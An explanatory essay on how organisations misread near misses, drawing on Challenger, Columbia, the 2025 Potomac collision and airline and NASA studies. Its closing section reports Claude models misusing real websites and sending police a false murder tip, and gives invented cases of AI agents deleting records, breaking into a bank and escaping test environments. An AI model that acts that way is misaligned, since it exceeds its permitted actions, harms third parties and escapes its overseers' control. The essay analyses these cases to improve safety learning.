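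The worst case came from a flight in April 1985. A main ring in a nozzle joint, at the bottom of the booster, had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The backup ring was eroded too, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop flights until someone had resolved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. He put no constraint on the field joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later told him that a calculation that had failed for one kind of joint was suspect for the other.

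Mulloy testified that the constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was within "our experience base". Under that test, each flight that returned safely with worse damage made the same damage easier to accept next time, so the standard could fall without anyone deciding to lower it.

A safety check may have caused some of the damage. NASA raised the air pressure it used to test whether the rings sealed, and the higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that shielded them from hot gas. The share of flights with damage in a nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the pressure went up. NASA and Thiokol knew about the holes but wanted to be sure the rings were sealing.

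In August 1985, Thiokol also set up a task force to fix the joint, after its engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that a failure could kill the crew. But that month it told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to mark the problem as closed, although it had no fix. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on January 23, 1986, which Mulloy later called an error. Five days later, gas escaped through a field joint and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

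### Foam strikes before Columbia

Insulating foam covered the Shuttle's external tank, and NASA's specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles, and NASA had to replace more than 300 of them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives two counts that are easy to confuse. Pictures showed foam of any size coming off the tank on 65 of the 79 flights for which NASA had images. On a much smaller number of flights, a large piece came off the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near one of the points where the tank was attached to the orbiter. That happened on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, including Columbia's last. These are the six earlier losses:

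| Flight | Foam lost from the left ramp | NASA's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Logged an In-Flight Anomaly and closed it after repairing the tiles |
| January 1990 | Part of a 28-inch hole that extended into the ramp | Logged an anomaly and made vent holes in nearby foam |
| June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Logged two anomalies; one office closed its own as an "accepted flight risk", the other as not a safety issue |
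| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | None, because nobody noticed |
| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | None, because nobody noticed |
| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Logged no anomaly, but asked for a cause and a fix |

NASA had to resolve any problem labelled an In-Flight Anomaly, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. In October 2002, the team that studied launch photographs recommended logging one, but managers refused. They gave the tank's engineers until December 5 to report, although the next launch was due on November 10. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight.

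Managers at the review for the November launch read on a slide that foam had not caused "Safety of Flight" damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area again. In its calculation, the office left out three of the known losses and gave equal weight to the right ramp, although no one had ever seen it shed foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later put the chance of losing foam from the ramp at about 10% per flight.

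NASA had reacted differently to a near miss in December 1988. Debris, probably from the nose of a booster, knocked a tile off Atlantis. A thick aluminium plate happened to be underneath and may have kept the heat from burning through. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. When foam hit Columbia during launch in January 2003, managers declined to have the crew inspect the damage or to request pictures from orbit. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

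After an unusually damaging launch in 1997, NASA's engineers tested changes to the foam over nine missions, so the agency did not simply become more relaxed with every flight. They stopped when shedding from that part of the tank reached what managers considered an "acceptable level". According to the Board, this was about the level that had been usual before.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standards as normal. She developed the idea in her study of the Challenger launch, where she argues that people at NASA mostly believed they were following the rules. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board applied the idea to foam strikes on the shuttle.

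Unlike outcome bias, which is a mistake in one person's judgement, normalization of deviance can continue after that person leaves. NASA's paperwork helped keep it going. A hazard report that treated foam damage as an accepted risk in 1992 helped justify the decision to keep flying in 2002. NASA also called a problem "in-family" if it had seen, analysed and understood it before. Managers could approve damage beyond the official limits as in-family if it had happened before. A new manager who applied that rule could clear the Shuttle to fly even if earlier flights had not made them feel any safer.

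Schedules also put pressure on people who were still worried. In 2002, NASA was committed to delivering a section of the International Space Station on February 19, 2004, which meant preparing and launching ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Logging the October foam loss as an anomaly could have delayed the next launch, and the Board concluded that the schedule appeared to have influenced the decision not to log it as one. One employee thought the pressure probably affected people's decisions even if they did not want it to.

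Warnings also weakened as they passed up the organisation. Senior Shuttle managers apparently did not know that Marshall had placed a launch constraint on the boosters, and the chief of the astronaut office called the joint "the secret seal". In 2003, the review before Columbia's launch did not cover the October foam loss because managers had logged it only as an "action", which the rules did not require them to discuss. Senior officials may therefore have accepted risks that they would have rejected if they had known about them.

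The experiments with NASA staff suggest that outcome bias could also have contributed, since they rated a fictional manager more highly after a lucky ending. The two explanations call for different remedies, because training managers to recognise the role of luck would help with outcome bias but do much less for a manager who never hears about the near miss.

### Feynman's objection

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, objected to how officials used earlier flights as evidence of safety. They claimed a safety factor of three because the worst erosion in January 1985 reached only a third of the ring's radius, while a ring in a test did not fail until the cut was a full radius deep.

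Feynman compared the O-ring erosion to a crack in a bridge that is carrying only the load it was built for. If the crack goes a third of the way through a beam, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam should not have cracked at all. The erosion also varied between flights, and nobody understood why. Thiokol predicted it with a curve fitted to data, but some of the data points were twice as high as the curve. So nobody could be confident that the next flight would not produce much deeper erosion.

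He also compared the argument to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next". The comparison is slightly unfair because NASA, unlike a roulette player, did not know the odds, so each safe flight did provide some evidence about them, though very little. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance that all 24 flights before Challenger's last would return safely, so their safe return gave little reason to favour one estimate over the other.

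The damaged rings were better evidence of the risk than the safe landings. Feynman pointed out that if the chance of failure were 1 in 100,000, almost every flight should have been perfect. Some flights had trouble and near failures, as would be expected if the chance were much higher.

### How a quiet period can increase the danger

Regulators can become too comfortable in much the same way. Bhardwaj and Akkermans (2024), in *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices*, simulated how companies with hazardous operations deal with their regulators. They used a system dynamics model, in which quantities such as trust and oversight affect one another over time.

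In Bhardwaj and Akkermans's model, a long period without a disaster makes both the company and its regulator more confident. The regulator cooperates more closely with the company and keeps its oversight limited, so the danger can grow unnoticed. Both sides take the continued absence of a disaster as a sign that the arrangement works, and the loop continues until a disaster breaks it. They call this a "confidence trap". They attribute it to everyday pressures and constraints, and reject the usual explanation that companies capture their regulators. Some cooperation is necessary, so they look for a level that is neither too low nor too high.

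The people involved may not notice the risk growing. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the risk of a disaster starts at 1% a year and the regulator cuts inspections by a tenth after each quiet year. If the risk is inversely proportional to the number of inspections, it nearly triples in ten years. Yet there is an 84% chance of no disaster in that time, and the regulator may well conclude that the missing inspections were unnecessary. A near miss could break the loop if people take it as a warning, but if they count it as a success, it has the same effect as a quiet year.

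The simulation shows that such a loop could lead to a disaster, but not how often it does. Bhardwaj and Akkermans built the model partly from accounts of real disasters, so its ability to reproduce them is not surprising. A better test would be whether it predicts which companies and regulators stay safe for decades.

### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. A helicopter flying along the river's east bank at 200 feet, the maximum altitude for its route, would pass only about 75 feet below a plane making a normal approach to runway 33. The gap would be smaller if the helicopter flew farther out over the water.

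The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) includes counts of earlier encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport:

| Type of encounter | Period | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close calls in airline pilots' voluntary reports | 2020 to 2024 | 18 a year |
| Close calls in controllers' mandatory reports | 2013 to 2024 | 8 a year |
| Cockpit alerts telling an airline crew how to avoid a helicopter | 2021 to 2024 | 1.6 a month |
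| Aircraft within 500 feet of each other, on two helicopter routes | 2018 to 2025 | 5.6 a month |
| Aircraft within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 2021 to 2024 | 390 a month |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. The last two rely on position data and include cases in which a pilot could see the other aircraft and was keeping a safe distance. Most of the 390 monthly encounters were probably not near misses. The pilots' reports are a better guide to how often someone was alarmed, but they leave out encounters that nobody noticed or reported.

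Some people tried to act on the warnings. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group that included the airport's controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the route, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not adopt the proposal. The group also wanted to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for ground movements.

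Others had little idea of the danger. The Army had no reports of near misses in the area, and neither the airline nor the pilots' union had identified a higher risk of collision there. An automated FAA system flagged 874 encounters near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. According to AVweb, the NTSB found that the probable cause included the FAA's failure to regularly review its helicopter routes and the available data.

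This is good evidence that an organisation can leave a hazard in place despite many warnings, but weaker evidence that near misses made the organisation more tolerant of risk. The NTSB describes scattered data and rejected proposals. Its account does not show that FAA officials felt safer each time two aircraft missed each other, or that they would have moved the route if there had been fewer close calls. At NASA, by contrast, managers explicitly used earlier flights to justify the next one.

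### Are these cases picked with hindsight?

Tinsley and colleagues write that several near misses came before every disaster and business crisis they studied, and that people ignored or misread most of them. But they chose cases that had already gone wrong, and near misses, like the anomalies that come before nuclear accidents, may be just as common in organisations that never have a disaster. If so, near misses would not have helped anyone tell which organisations were in danger.

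This is a serious objection to the Shuttle cases as well. Investigators read every waiver for the booster joints because a booster joint had failed. If they had picked another part at random, they might have found managers accepting similar damage that never led to an accident. NASA may also have relaxed some limits for good reasons, after learning that a fault was less dangerous than it looked, but nobody writes long public reports about those decisions.

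Feynman partly answered this by examining the Shuttle's main engines, which had worked properly on Challenger's last flight. He found the same gradual loosening of standards there. The FAA treated a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. NASA first limited the blades' running time to the point where it had already seen cracks. Some people then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, which would make cracks a maintenance problem.

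So the loosening extended beyond the part that failed, which supports the idea that it was a habit at NASA. But the main engines never destroyed a Shuttle, so people could not tell where the disaster would come from by finding the habit in one part of the spacecraft.

Hindsight can also make the fatal problem look more obvious than it was. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers had failed to prevent a "predictable accident". Yet Michael Weeks, the NASA official who signed the 1983 waiver, said people had considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. Before the Columbia accident, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback had estimated in a 1990 study that the risk of losing an orbiter because of its tiles was about 1 in 1,000 per flight, and that debris accounted for about 40% of that risk. A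 manager who relied on this estimate could have thought debris was a small part of the danger of spaceflight.

The best reply is that some warnings were written before the disasters. Ray's memo dates from 1978 and Boisjoly's from July 1985, so later events could not have influenced either one. However, investigators chose which memos to quote after they knew what had failed. To judge how much attention such a memo deserved, we would need to know how many others predicted catastrophe and were wrong.

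### Counting the flights when nothing happened

Uneventful cases can strengthen a warning as well as weaken it. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident also included the flights without damage, and found that damage had occurred on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but only three times in 20 flights at 66°F or warmer. The temperature forecast for Challenger's launch was far lower than on any earlier flight.

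Cold still looks like a danger when only flights with the higher leak-test pressure in their field joints are compared. NASA had introduced that pressure before all four cold flights, so it could be what damaged the joints instead. The Commission's figures include only 15 flights with the higher pressure, but all four cold ones had damage in those joints, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones.

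The foam count has a similar problem. Five of the seven known losses from the bipod ramp were on Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board decided that the likely reason was that Columbia had carried a suitable camera for longer than most of the other orbiters, though the losses had at first looked like a trend that NASA should have noticed. The camera may not explain the whole difference, because by the Board's figures Columbia lost foam on 5 of the 26 flights with pictures of the ramp, and the other orbiters on 2 of 47. With so few losses, the remaining difference could easily be chance.

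Washington would not have stood out for its rate of cockpit instructions to avoid another aircraft. Between 2020 and 2025, planes there received 13.9 per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But planes do not receive these instructions below 900 feet, and the collision happened well below that height. A comparison of airports therefore needs to count the right events, as well as including airports that had no accident.

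### What comparison would settle it?

The claim that near misses make organisations more tolerant needs a different test from the claim that near misses foreshadow disasters.

To test whether near misses make an organisation more tolerant of risk, researchers could take every fault it logged in a given period, whether or not the fault later caused an accident. They could then compare how often managers relaxed a limit after a harmless fault with how often they did so after a trouble-free run. To reduce the effect of hindsight, the people judging whether each change was justified should not know how things turned out.

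To test whether near misses foreshadow disasters, researchers would have to choose the plants, airports or spacecraft parts before knowing which fail. They would then compare those that had many near misses with those that had few, allowing for how much each was used. A busy airport will have more near misses and more accidents because it has more flights.

Disasters are so rare that even a large study might not find a difference. Suppose a midair collision happens once in 1,000 years at an airport with many close encounters, and once in 3,000 years at an airport with few. If researchers followed 100 airports of each kind for ten years, they would expect about one collision in the first group and probably none in the second. To detect a difference, they would need to study something more common, such as minor accidents.

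Statistical studies of airlines and of NASA's anomaly reports partly address this, because they include flights and missions that ended well. Helicopter routes at different airports are still hard to compare, because the NTSB found that there was no standard definition of when two aircraft are too close. After the collision, the FAA analysed helicopter routes at other US airports but left Washington out. It later told the NTSB that it had studied Washington separately, but had not shared the results by the time the NTSB published its report. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define close encounters and publish a database of them.

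## What makes organisations treat near misses as warnings?

Organisations are most likely to treat a near miss as a warning when it looks dangerous, usually because similar events have caused accidents before. US airlines became safer after near misses of that kind, but not after ones that looked harmless. At NASA, staff reported more near misses when the organisation emphasised safety and when a mission had more at stake. It is less clear that reporting systems and review meetings change what an organisation does next.

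### Which near misses do airlines learn from?

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether airlines improve after accidents and near misses. Airlines improved after both their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

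The data covered 64 US commercial airlines, according to a press release on Newswise. The airlines paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, but did not look closely at aircraft rolling on the runway when they should have been stopped. In Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Madsen says that airlines learn from a near miss when it fits a category they recognise and they know that events in that category have caused accidents.

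Madsen says he does not mean the near misses that make the news. In February 2023, for example, a FedEx cargo plane passed over a Southwest Airlines jet in Austin, Texas, and federal investigators believed the two had come within 100 feet of each other (Koenig, 2023). A near miss like that will probably be investigated even if the airlines involved are bad at learning.

Madsen and colleagues used fixed-effects Poisson regressions, which are a way of analysing counts of events. A simple version looks like this:

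expected number of accidents = flights × e^(c + b × near misses)

Here c varies by airline and captures lasting differences between airlines, such as their routes. The coefficient b shows how an airline's expected number of accidents changes as it has more near misses. If b were −0.02, ten more near misses would multiply that number by e^(−0.2), or 0.82, a fall of 18%. If b were zero, near misses would not change it.

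This method compares each airline with its own record, so an airline that is always less safe than the others does not distort the result. It handles other changes at the same airline less well. After a fire on board, for example, a regulator might order inspections, and the airline would become safer even if its managers had learned nothing.

Madsen and colleagues found that airlines failed to improve after harmless-looking near misses. If the near misses had made the airlines bolder, safety would have declined, which the study did not find. The study is therefore good evidence that airlines miss chances to learn, but it does not show the near-miss effect in airlines.

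### Why might a harmless-looking event teach less?

Madsen and colleagues argue that when managers mistake a near miss for a success, they settle into their existing practices and look less hard for improvements. They give the example of Southwest Flight 1455, which on March 5, 2000, went through a metal blast fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk". This approach had worked before, even though the runway was rather short for a Boeing 737, so each earlier landing would have looked like an ordinary success that didn't need investigating.

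Airlines also have far too many small errors to investigate them all. Madsen cites studies in which crews made at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would have about 680 such flights, so it has to choose which errors to study. Starting with the kinds that have already caused accidents is sensible, but it leaves the airline exposed to kinds that haven't caused one yet.

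Hospitals also have difficulty learning from near misses. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* defines a near miss as an incident that does not reach the patient, and notes that these are harder to learn from than incidents that do. If a nurse catches the wrong dose in time, the patient doesn't need treatment for it and the family doesn't ask for an explanation.

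However, harmless-looking events may really be less dangerous, which would make the airline study harder to interpret. Suppose onboard fires cause 20 of every 100 accidents, and aircraft that roll when they should be stopped cause one. If airlines learn equally well from both and halve each danger, they prevent ten accidents in every 100 by reducing fires and half of one by reducing rolling. A study could easily detect the first improvement and miss the second. Researchers could test whether airlines learn from rolling incidents by checking whether aircraft rolled less often after an airline had a few of them, whatever happened to its accident rate.

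The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition of a near miss, as quoted by Georgetown University, includes any occurrence short of an accident that "could have affected the safety of operation". Many such events never had a real chance of ending in disaster, so an airline that ignored some of them may have been right to do so.

Even so, the airline results agree with the hurricane experiments, where people prepared less after reading about a harmless near miss than about one with some visible bad news. Agreement between such different studies makes it more likely that visible danger matters.

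An organisation that waits for visible danger may also forget what it has learned. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler found that organisations cycle between learning and forgetting, and typically start learning after a serious accident (summarised in UT Austin, 2016). An airline that goes many years without an accident therefore needs near misses more to keep its attention on safety.

### When the near miss happens to somebody else

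Banks can also benefit from other institutions' narrow escapes. In *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, Kim and Miner (2007) studied whether US commercial banks learned from the failures and near-failures of other banks and of thrifts (savings institutions). They judged learning by whether it helped a bank survive, and found that failures and near-failures in the local market were more useful than those elsewhere.

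When a bank nearly fails, the trouble usually shows up as losses that outsiders can see, so it is more like a fire on board a plane than a plane that rolls a few feet. Distance may matter more for banks than for airlines because lending depends on local conditions. Banks in the same town may share hazards because they lent to the same property developers, but airlines on opposite coasts may also share hazards if they fly the same model of aircraft. It would make sense for both banks and airlines to learn most from organisations that face the same hazards.

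The banking result has other possible explanations. When a local bank fails, its rivals may survive longer because they pick up its customers. This explanation fits near-failures less well, since the troubled bank stays in business. But a run of local trouble may also have driven out the weakest banks, leaving those that were stronger to begin with.

### Safety messages at NASA

In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and Rogers looked for conditions that an organisation could change. They used a database of anomaly reports from unmanned NASA missions to study how safety climate and a mission's stakes were related to how often staff reported near misses. Safety climate is staff's shared sense of how much their organisation values safety against other goals.

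Staff reported near misses at a higher rate when the safety climate was stronger and when the stakes were higher. The two factors also interacted, meaning that the effect of each depended on the other. Suppose a typical mission produces 10 reports, a stronger safety climate alone raises this to 12, and higher stakes alone raise it to 13. If the two effects were independent, a mission with both would produce 15 or 16 reports. If it produced 20, each factor would be strengthening the other's effect.

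The researchers expected a safety climate to make people pay more attention to how a good result came about. They followed up with laboratory experiments, because a database can't show what people were paying attention to. Some versions of the mission case described NASA as putting safety first, and others as tolerant of risk. They also varied the stakes by changing the project's cost. A safety climate and higher stakes each independently made people more likely to tell a near miss from a success.

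Ideally, people would also give less credit to a careless manager whose mission went smoothly, because skipping a peer review is a bad idea even when the flight has no problems. If a safety message lowers only the near-miss manager's rating, people are still judging by the outcome, but they are at least noticing that something went wrong. For preventing accidents, noticing this may matter more than marking down the manager whose mission went smoothly.

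*Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three similar studies with MBA students and with NASA managers and contractors. Participants examined near misses more critically after subtle cues that promoted accountability, the importance of the project or an aversion to risk. These cues cost little, but psychologists have had trouble replicating many results that depend on subtle cues. Staff may also stop noticing a slogan they see every day for years.

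Staff also get messages that discourage caution. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's managers had a screensaver that counted down to a Space Station deadline. It showed them what mattered to headquarters, probably more convincingly than a safety poster could. A strong safety climate presumably depends on how an organisation treats people who delay a launch.

The finding about stakes implies that if people look harder at expensive projects, they will miss more problems on cheap ones. Yet a cheap satellite may carry the same valve as an expensive one, and it would be better to discover on the cheap one that the valve sticks.

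### More danger or more attention?

The laboratory experiments matter because a rate of reporting is ambiguous. The number of reports is the number of near misses multiplied by the share that people notice and report, and either can change. Suppose a company persuades its staff to take near misses seriously:

| | Near misses | Share reported | Reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 200 | 10% | 20 |
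| After | 100 | 40% | 40 |

Reports have doubled while the danger has halved. A manager who sees only the last column might conclude that the campaign had backfired.

The same problem affects the NASA database. High-stakes missions may carry more instruments, so more can go wrong, and have more engineers to record it. A safety climate could also prevent some near misses, in which case the increase in reports would understate how much more attentive people were. In the experiments, the researchers decide whether a near miss has happened, so only the participants' judgement of it can change.

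The New York Times, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls*, found that near misses in NASA's aviation database had more than doubled in ten years. The newspaper could not tell whether flying had become less safe or people had reported more near misses.

Managers' commitment to safety can lead construction workers to report more incidents while fewer actually occur, according to work by Jiang and colleagues described in *Improving Safety Performance of Construction Workers through Learning from Incidents*. To see this, a company needs a second measure that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as medical records of injuries.

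Automatic recording gets around the problem of willingness but still leaves people to decide what the events mean. Madsen and colleagues cite a month of surveillance data from four US airports with advanced equipment for tracking movements on the ground. No aircraft collided on a taxiway, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. The last column below follows from the other two:

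| Airport | Times within three seconds of a possible collision | Aircraft interactions | Rate per 100,000 interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York (JFK) | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most events but a slightly lower rate than Minneapolis. Memphis had by far the highest rate, but five events are too few to be confident in it. Madsen and colleagues ask whether the close encounters at Atlanta are a sign of danger or of skill at moving aircraft close together. To find out, someone would have to look at what happened in those three seconds, because the counts don't show whether a pilot braked or the other aircraft just happened to turn.

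### Does confidential reporting change decisions?

Confidential reporting makes it less risky to admit a mistake. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System offers pilots limited immunity, so they probably report events to it that they would otherwise keep to themselves.

It is harder to show that the reports change decisions. Pilots' reports exposed the danger of flying behind Boeing 757s and of the helicopter route near Washington, but officials didn't remove either danger before an accident. Both cases come from investigations of failure, and a report that led to a fix, such as repainting a confusing runway sign, would be much less well known. The two cases still show that a good reporting system isn't enough to ensure that officials act in time.

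The airline study found that airlines improved after certain near misses. But it did not compare airlines that had confidential reporting with airlines that lacked it, so it also cannot show whether such reporting helped.

Other industries have the same gap. Most mining companies require workers to report near misses, but Demich, Haas and McGuire say it is unclear how the reports influence later efforts to reduce risk (*The use of workers' near-miss reports to improve organizational management*). Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health therefore analysed three months of reports from every site of one company. Such a study can show that a loose handrail was repaired after a worker reported it, but not whether someone would have fixed it anyway.

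*Hazard and Near-Miss Reporting* (Bhattacharya, 2019) reports that shipping companies' reporting programmes have had only limited success. If a company tries to get more reports by setting a quota of two near misses a month for every ship, each crew will probably find two, and the total will be a poor measure of how much danger the ships face or how attentive their crews are.

People also have to work out which reports matter. The safety researcher Carl Macrae studied how airline investigators do this, and a review of his work published by LSE describes the rules of thumb they use to interpret brief departures from normal. This kind of judgement, which would be hard to copy by buying a database, may explain why some airlines get more out of their reports than others.

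In a better test, researchers would introduce confidential reporting at some sites before others, in random order. They could then compare how soon each site fixed a known hazard and how many people got hurt there.

### Reviews that do not wait for a failure

Confidential reporting works only if someone recognises a near miss as worth reporting. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center has tried to avoid this problem by holding reviews, called Pause and Learn sessions, at set points in a project, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Edward Rogers, who introduced them, also worked on the NASA experiments about near misses.

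Rogers adapted the idea from the US Army's after-action reviews. Rogers (2013) explains in *The Knowledge Management Journey* that most NASA projects last for years, so the people who made an early design decision may have left by the end. Goddard therefore holds the sessions while the work is under way. KMWorld's *Project teams and KM—Part 3* describes a session as 90 minutes with a facilitator and 10 to 20 people from the project. Goddard can also call a session after a failure or a near miss.

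The sessions can pass lessons from one spacecraft to the next. In one session described by NASA (2013), staff who had worked on the Suomi NPP satellite sat at an inner table and discussed what had gone well and what they could have done better, while the team building a later satellite, JPSS-1, sat around them. The JPSS-1 team chose the topics, which included testing, the launch campaign and setting up the satellite after launch. They still had time to change their plans for all three.

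A prompt review can catch people's memories while they are fresh, but it doesn't eliminate hindsight bias, because once the event is over, everyone in the room knows how it ended. A team that meets the day after a lucky escape can still decide that the escape was inevitable. Day and Rogers (2013) therefore go too far when they write, in *Enhancing NASA's Performance as a Learning Organization*, that collecting information close to an event eliminates the bias of hindsight. Sessions held before a launch or a major test are the best protected from it.

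Most of the evidence that the sessions work comes from people who liked them. Rogers says that participants often call the session a lessons-learned activity in which they actually learned something, but people may enjoy a frank discussion without changing their plans for the spacecraft. Day and Rogers report "tremendous progress" at Goddard, but they describe what the centre did, not what changed as a result.

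Another of Goddard's practices affects decisions more directly. The centre has been linking each of its engineering design rules to the cases and lessons behind it, so when a project asks for a waiver, the people deciding can see why the rule exists. Something like this might have helped NASA in 1985, when managers were still calling the booster joint redundant. Goddard could test whether the links help by having engineers judge the reasons given for waivers it granted before and after adding them, without telling the engineers which are which.

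### Judging the decision before the result

A review board can avoid outcome bias almost completely by judging a decision before anyone knows the result, because nobody can be influenced by an outcome that has not happened yet. In the mission case, before launch, the board would write down its opinion of the skipped peer review and the late problem, so the angle of the sun could not later improve the manager's rating.

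We would need evidence to know whether such a board makes better decisions later. A board can be wrong before a launch as well as after one, particularly if it has already come to accept the fault. Reviewers may also be reluctant to criticise a colleague whose project is about to succeed. Most participants in the large repeat of the bypass experiment thought outcomes should count, so a board might quietly revise its opinion once the spacecraft was working.

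Making people accountable for how they decide can help. In *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, Markman and Tetlock compared people who felt accountable for how they made decisions with people who felt accountable only for their results. Reactions to a clear win and to a win that was nearly a loss differed more among those accountable for the process. This is close to what an organisation wants, because it needs people to notice when they nearly lost. But this is only a change in how people react, and they might still make the same choice next time.

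Accountability also has risks. People who have to explain a near miss to whoever decides their promotion have a reason to blame outside causes, such as the weather, and may think little about what they could have done differently.

A judgement made before launch can't include a fault nobody knew about, so after a near miss the board has to ask separately what the event revealed about the system.

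A board can also decide in advance what result would make it stop. For instance, it might hold the next flight if a seal comes back with more than a certain amount of damage. NASA had something like this before Challenger in the launch constraint on the boosters, but Mulloy kept waiving it. A limit set in advance can expose a near miss that people would otherwise explain away, but it will change the decision only if someone other than the person responsible for the schedule has to approve exceptions.

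### Paying people to prevent and to report

Even people who recognise a near miss may have good reasons not to report it. *Prevent or Report?*, by Bakshi and Peura, examines a firm that relies on a contractor both to prevent near misses and to report them. The firm cannot see how careful the contractor is, and usually does not see the near misses either.

Suppose a firm pays a contractor an extra $50,000 a year to keep an unreliable valve from sticking, because it can't watch him and has to make the effort worth his while. The work costs him $20,000 in time. If he reports that the valve stuck, the firm may investigate and replace it with a better one. The plant becomes safer, the firm no longer needs to pay for his vigilance, and he is $30,000 a year worse off. With three years left on his contract, he would want a reward of at least $90,000 to report one stuck valve, and a reward that large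 might tempt him to let it stick. (The numbers are invented, but this is how the conflict arises in Bakshi and Peura's model.)

Bakshi and Peura find that the firm may also choose not to record near misses, even when the contractor is willing to report them, so that it can give him stronger incentives to prevent them. It then relies on its existing precautions and loses the chance to make the process itself safer.

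Immunity for pilots involves a similar trade-off. The threat of a penalty encourages care but discourages reporting, while a complete amnesty would encourage reporting but reduce the incentive to take care. Limited immunity is a compromise, and the best limit presumably depends on how much of the danger comes from carelessness. If the main problem is a badly placed helicopter route, penalising pilots won't move it, and their reports are much more useful.

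Bakshi and Peura's work is a mathematical model, so it does not measure how often contractors stay silent for this reason. But it shows that silence about near misses is poor evidence of outcome bias, because a contractor might say nothing despite knowing exactly how close the plant came to an explosion. Researchers could distinguish deliberate silence from outcome bias by asking staff anonymously about unreported events. If staff describe those events as dangerous, better training in recognising near misses will not help much, and the firm should look at how it pays people.

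## How are AI incidents without harm being interpreted?

Companies and authorities mostly treated the best-known harmless AI incidents of 2026 as warnings, but their responses didn't always fix the problem. Anthropic reported in October that its Claude models had misused real websites and sent police a false tip about a murder, and that the company had cut its internal tests off from the live internet. The robotaxi company Waymo stopped freeway rides in May because its cars kept driving into closed construction zones. It resumed them in July, and in November California barred its driverless cars from freeways.

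The experiments described so far asked people about spacecraft, storms, oil rigs and computer files, and none involved an AI system that misbehaved. The idea that harmless AI incidents will make people take more risk with AI is therefore an inference from other fields. Researchers could test it by telling half of a group of AI engineers about a false tip that did no harm, telling the other half nothing, and asking everyone whether they would give the next model internet access.

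### Luck, safeguards and weak systems

A no-harm AI incident is an event in which an AI system behaves in an unintended or unsafe way and no significant harm follows. How reassuring that is depends on what prevented the harm. The examples here are invented:

| What prevented harm | Example | What to expect next time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luck | A robotaxi drives through a closed lane while the road crew is at lunch | The same behaviour could kill someone |
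| A safeguard that worked | A filter blocks an AI agent's attempt to delete a company's records | The filter will probably stop similar attempts |
| A system too weak to do damage | An AI agent tries to break into a bank and can't find a way in | A more capable agent may get in |

Only the robotaxi had a near miss in the strict sense, because it could well have hit someone and avoided doing so mainly by luck. A reliable filter would have stopped the agent on most other days too, so luck had little to do with it. But if the filter stops only half of such attempts, the outcome does depend on luck, and a blocked attempt is a near miss. The agent at the bank never had much chance of causing a disaster, but it showed that it would try.

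A failed attempt by a weak system becomes less reassuring as systems become more capable. Suppose an AI agent tries to escape its test environment in 1% of runs and succeeds in 1% of those attempts, so it gets out once in 10,000 runs. The developer trains the next version to try half as often, but it is also better at hacking and succeeds in 20% of its attempts. It gets out once in 1,000 runs, ten times as often as the earlier version.

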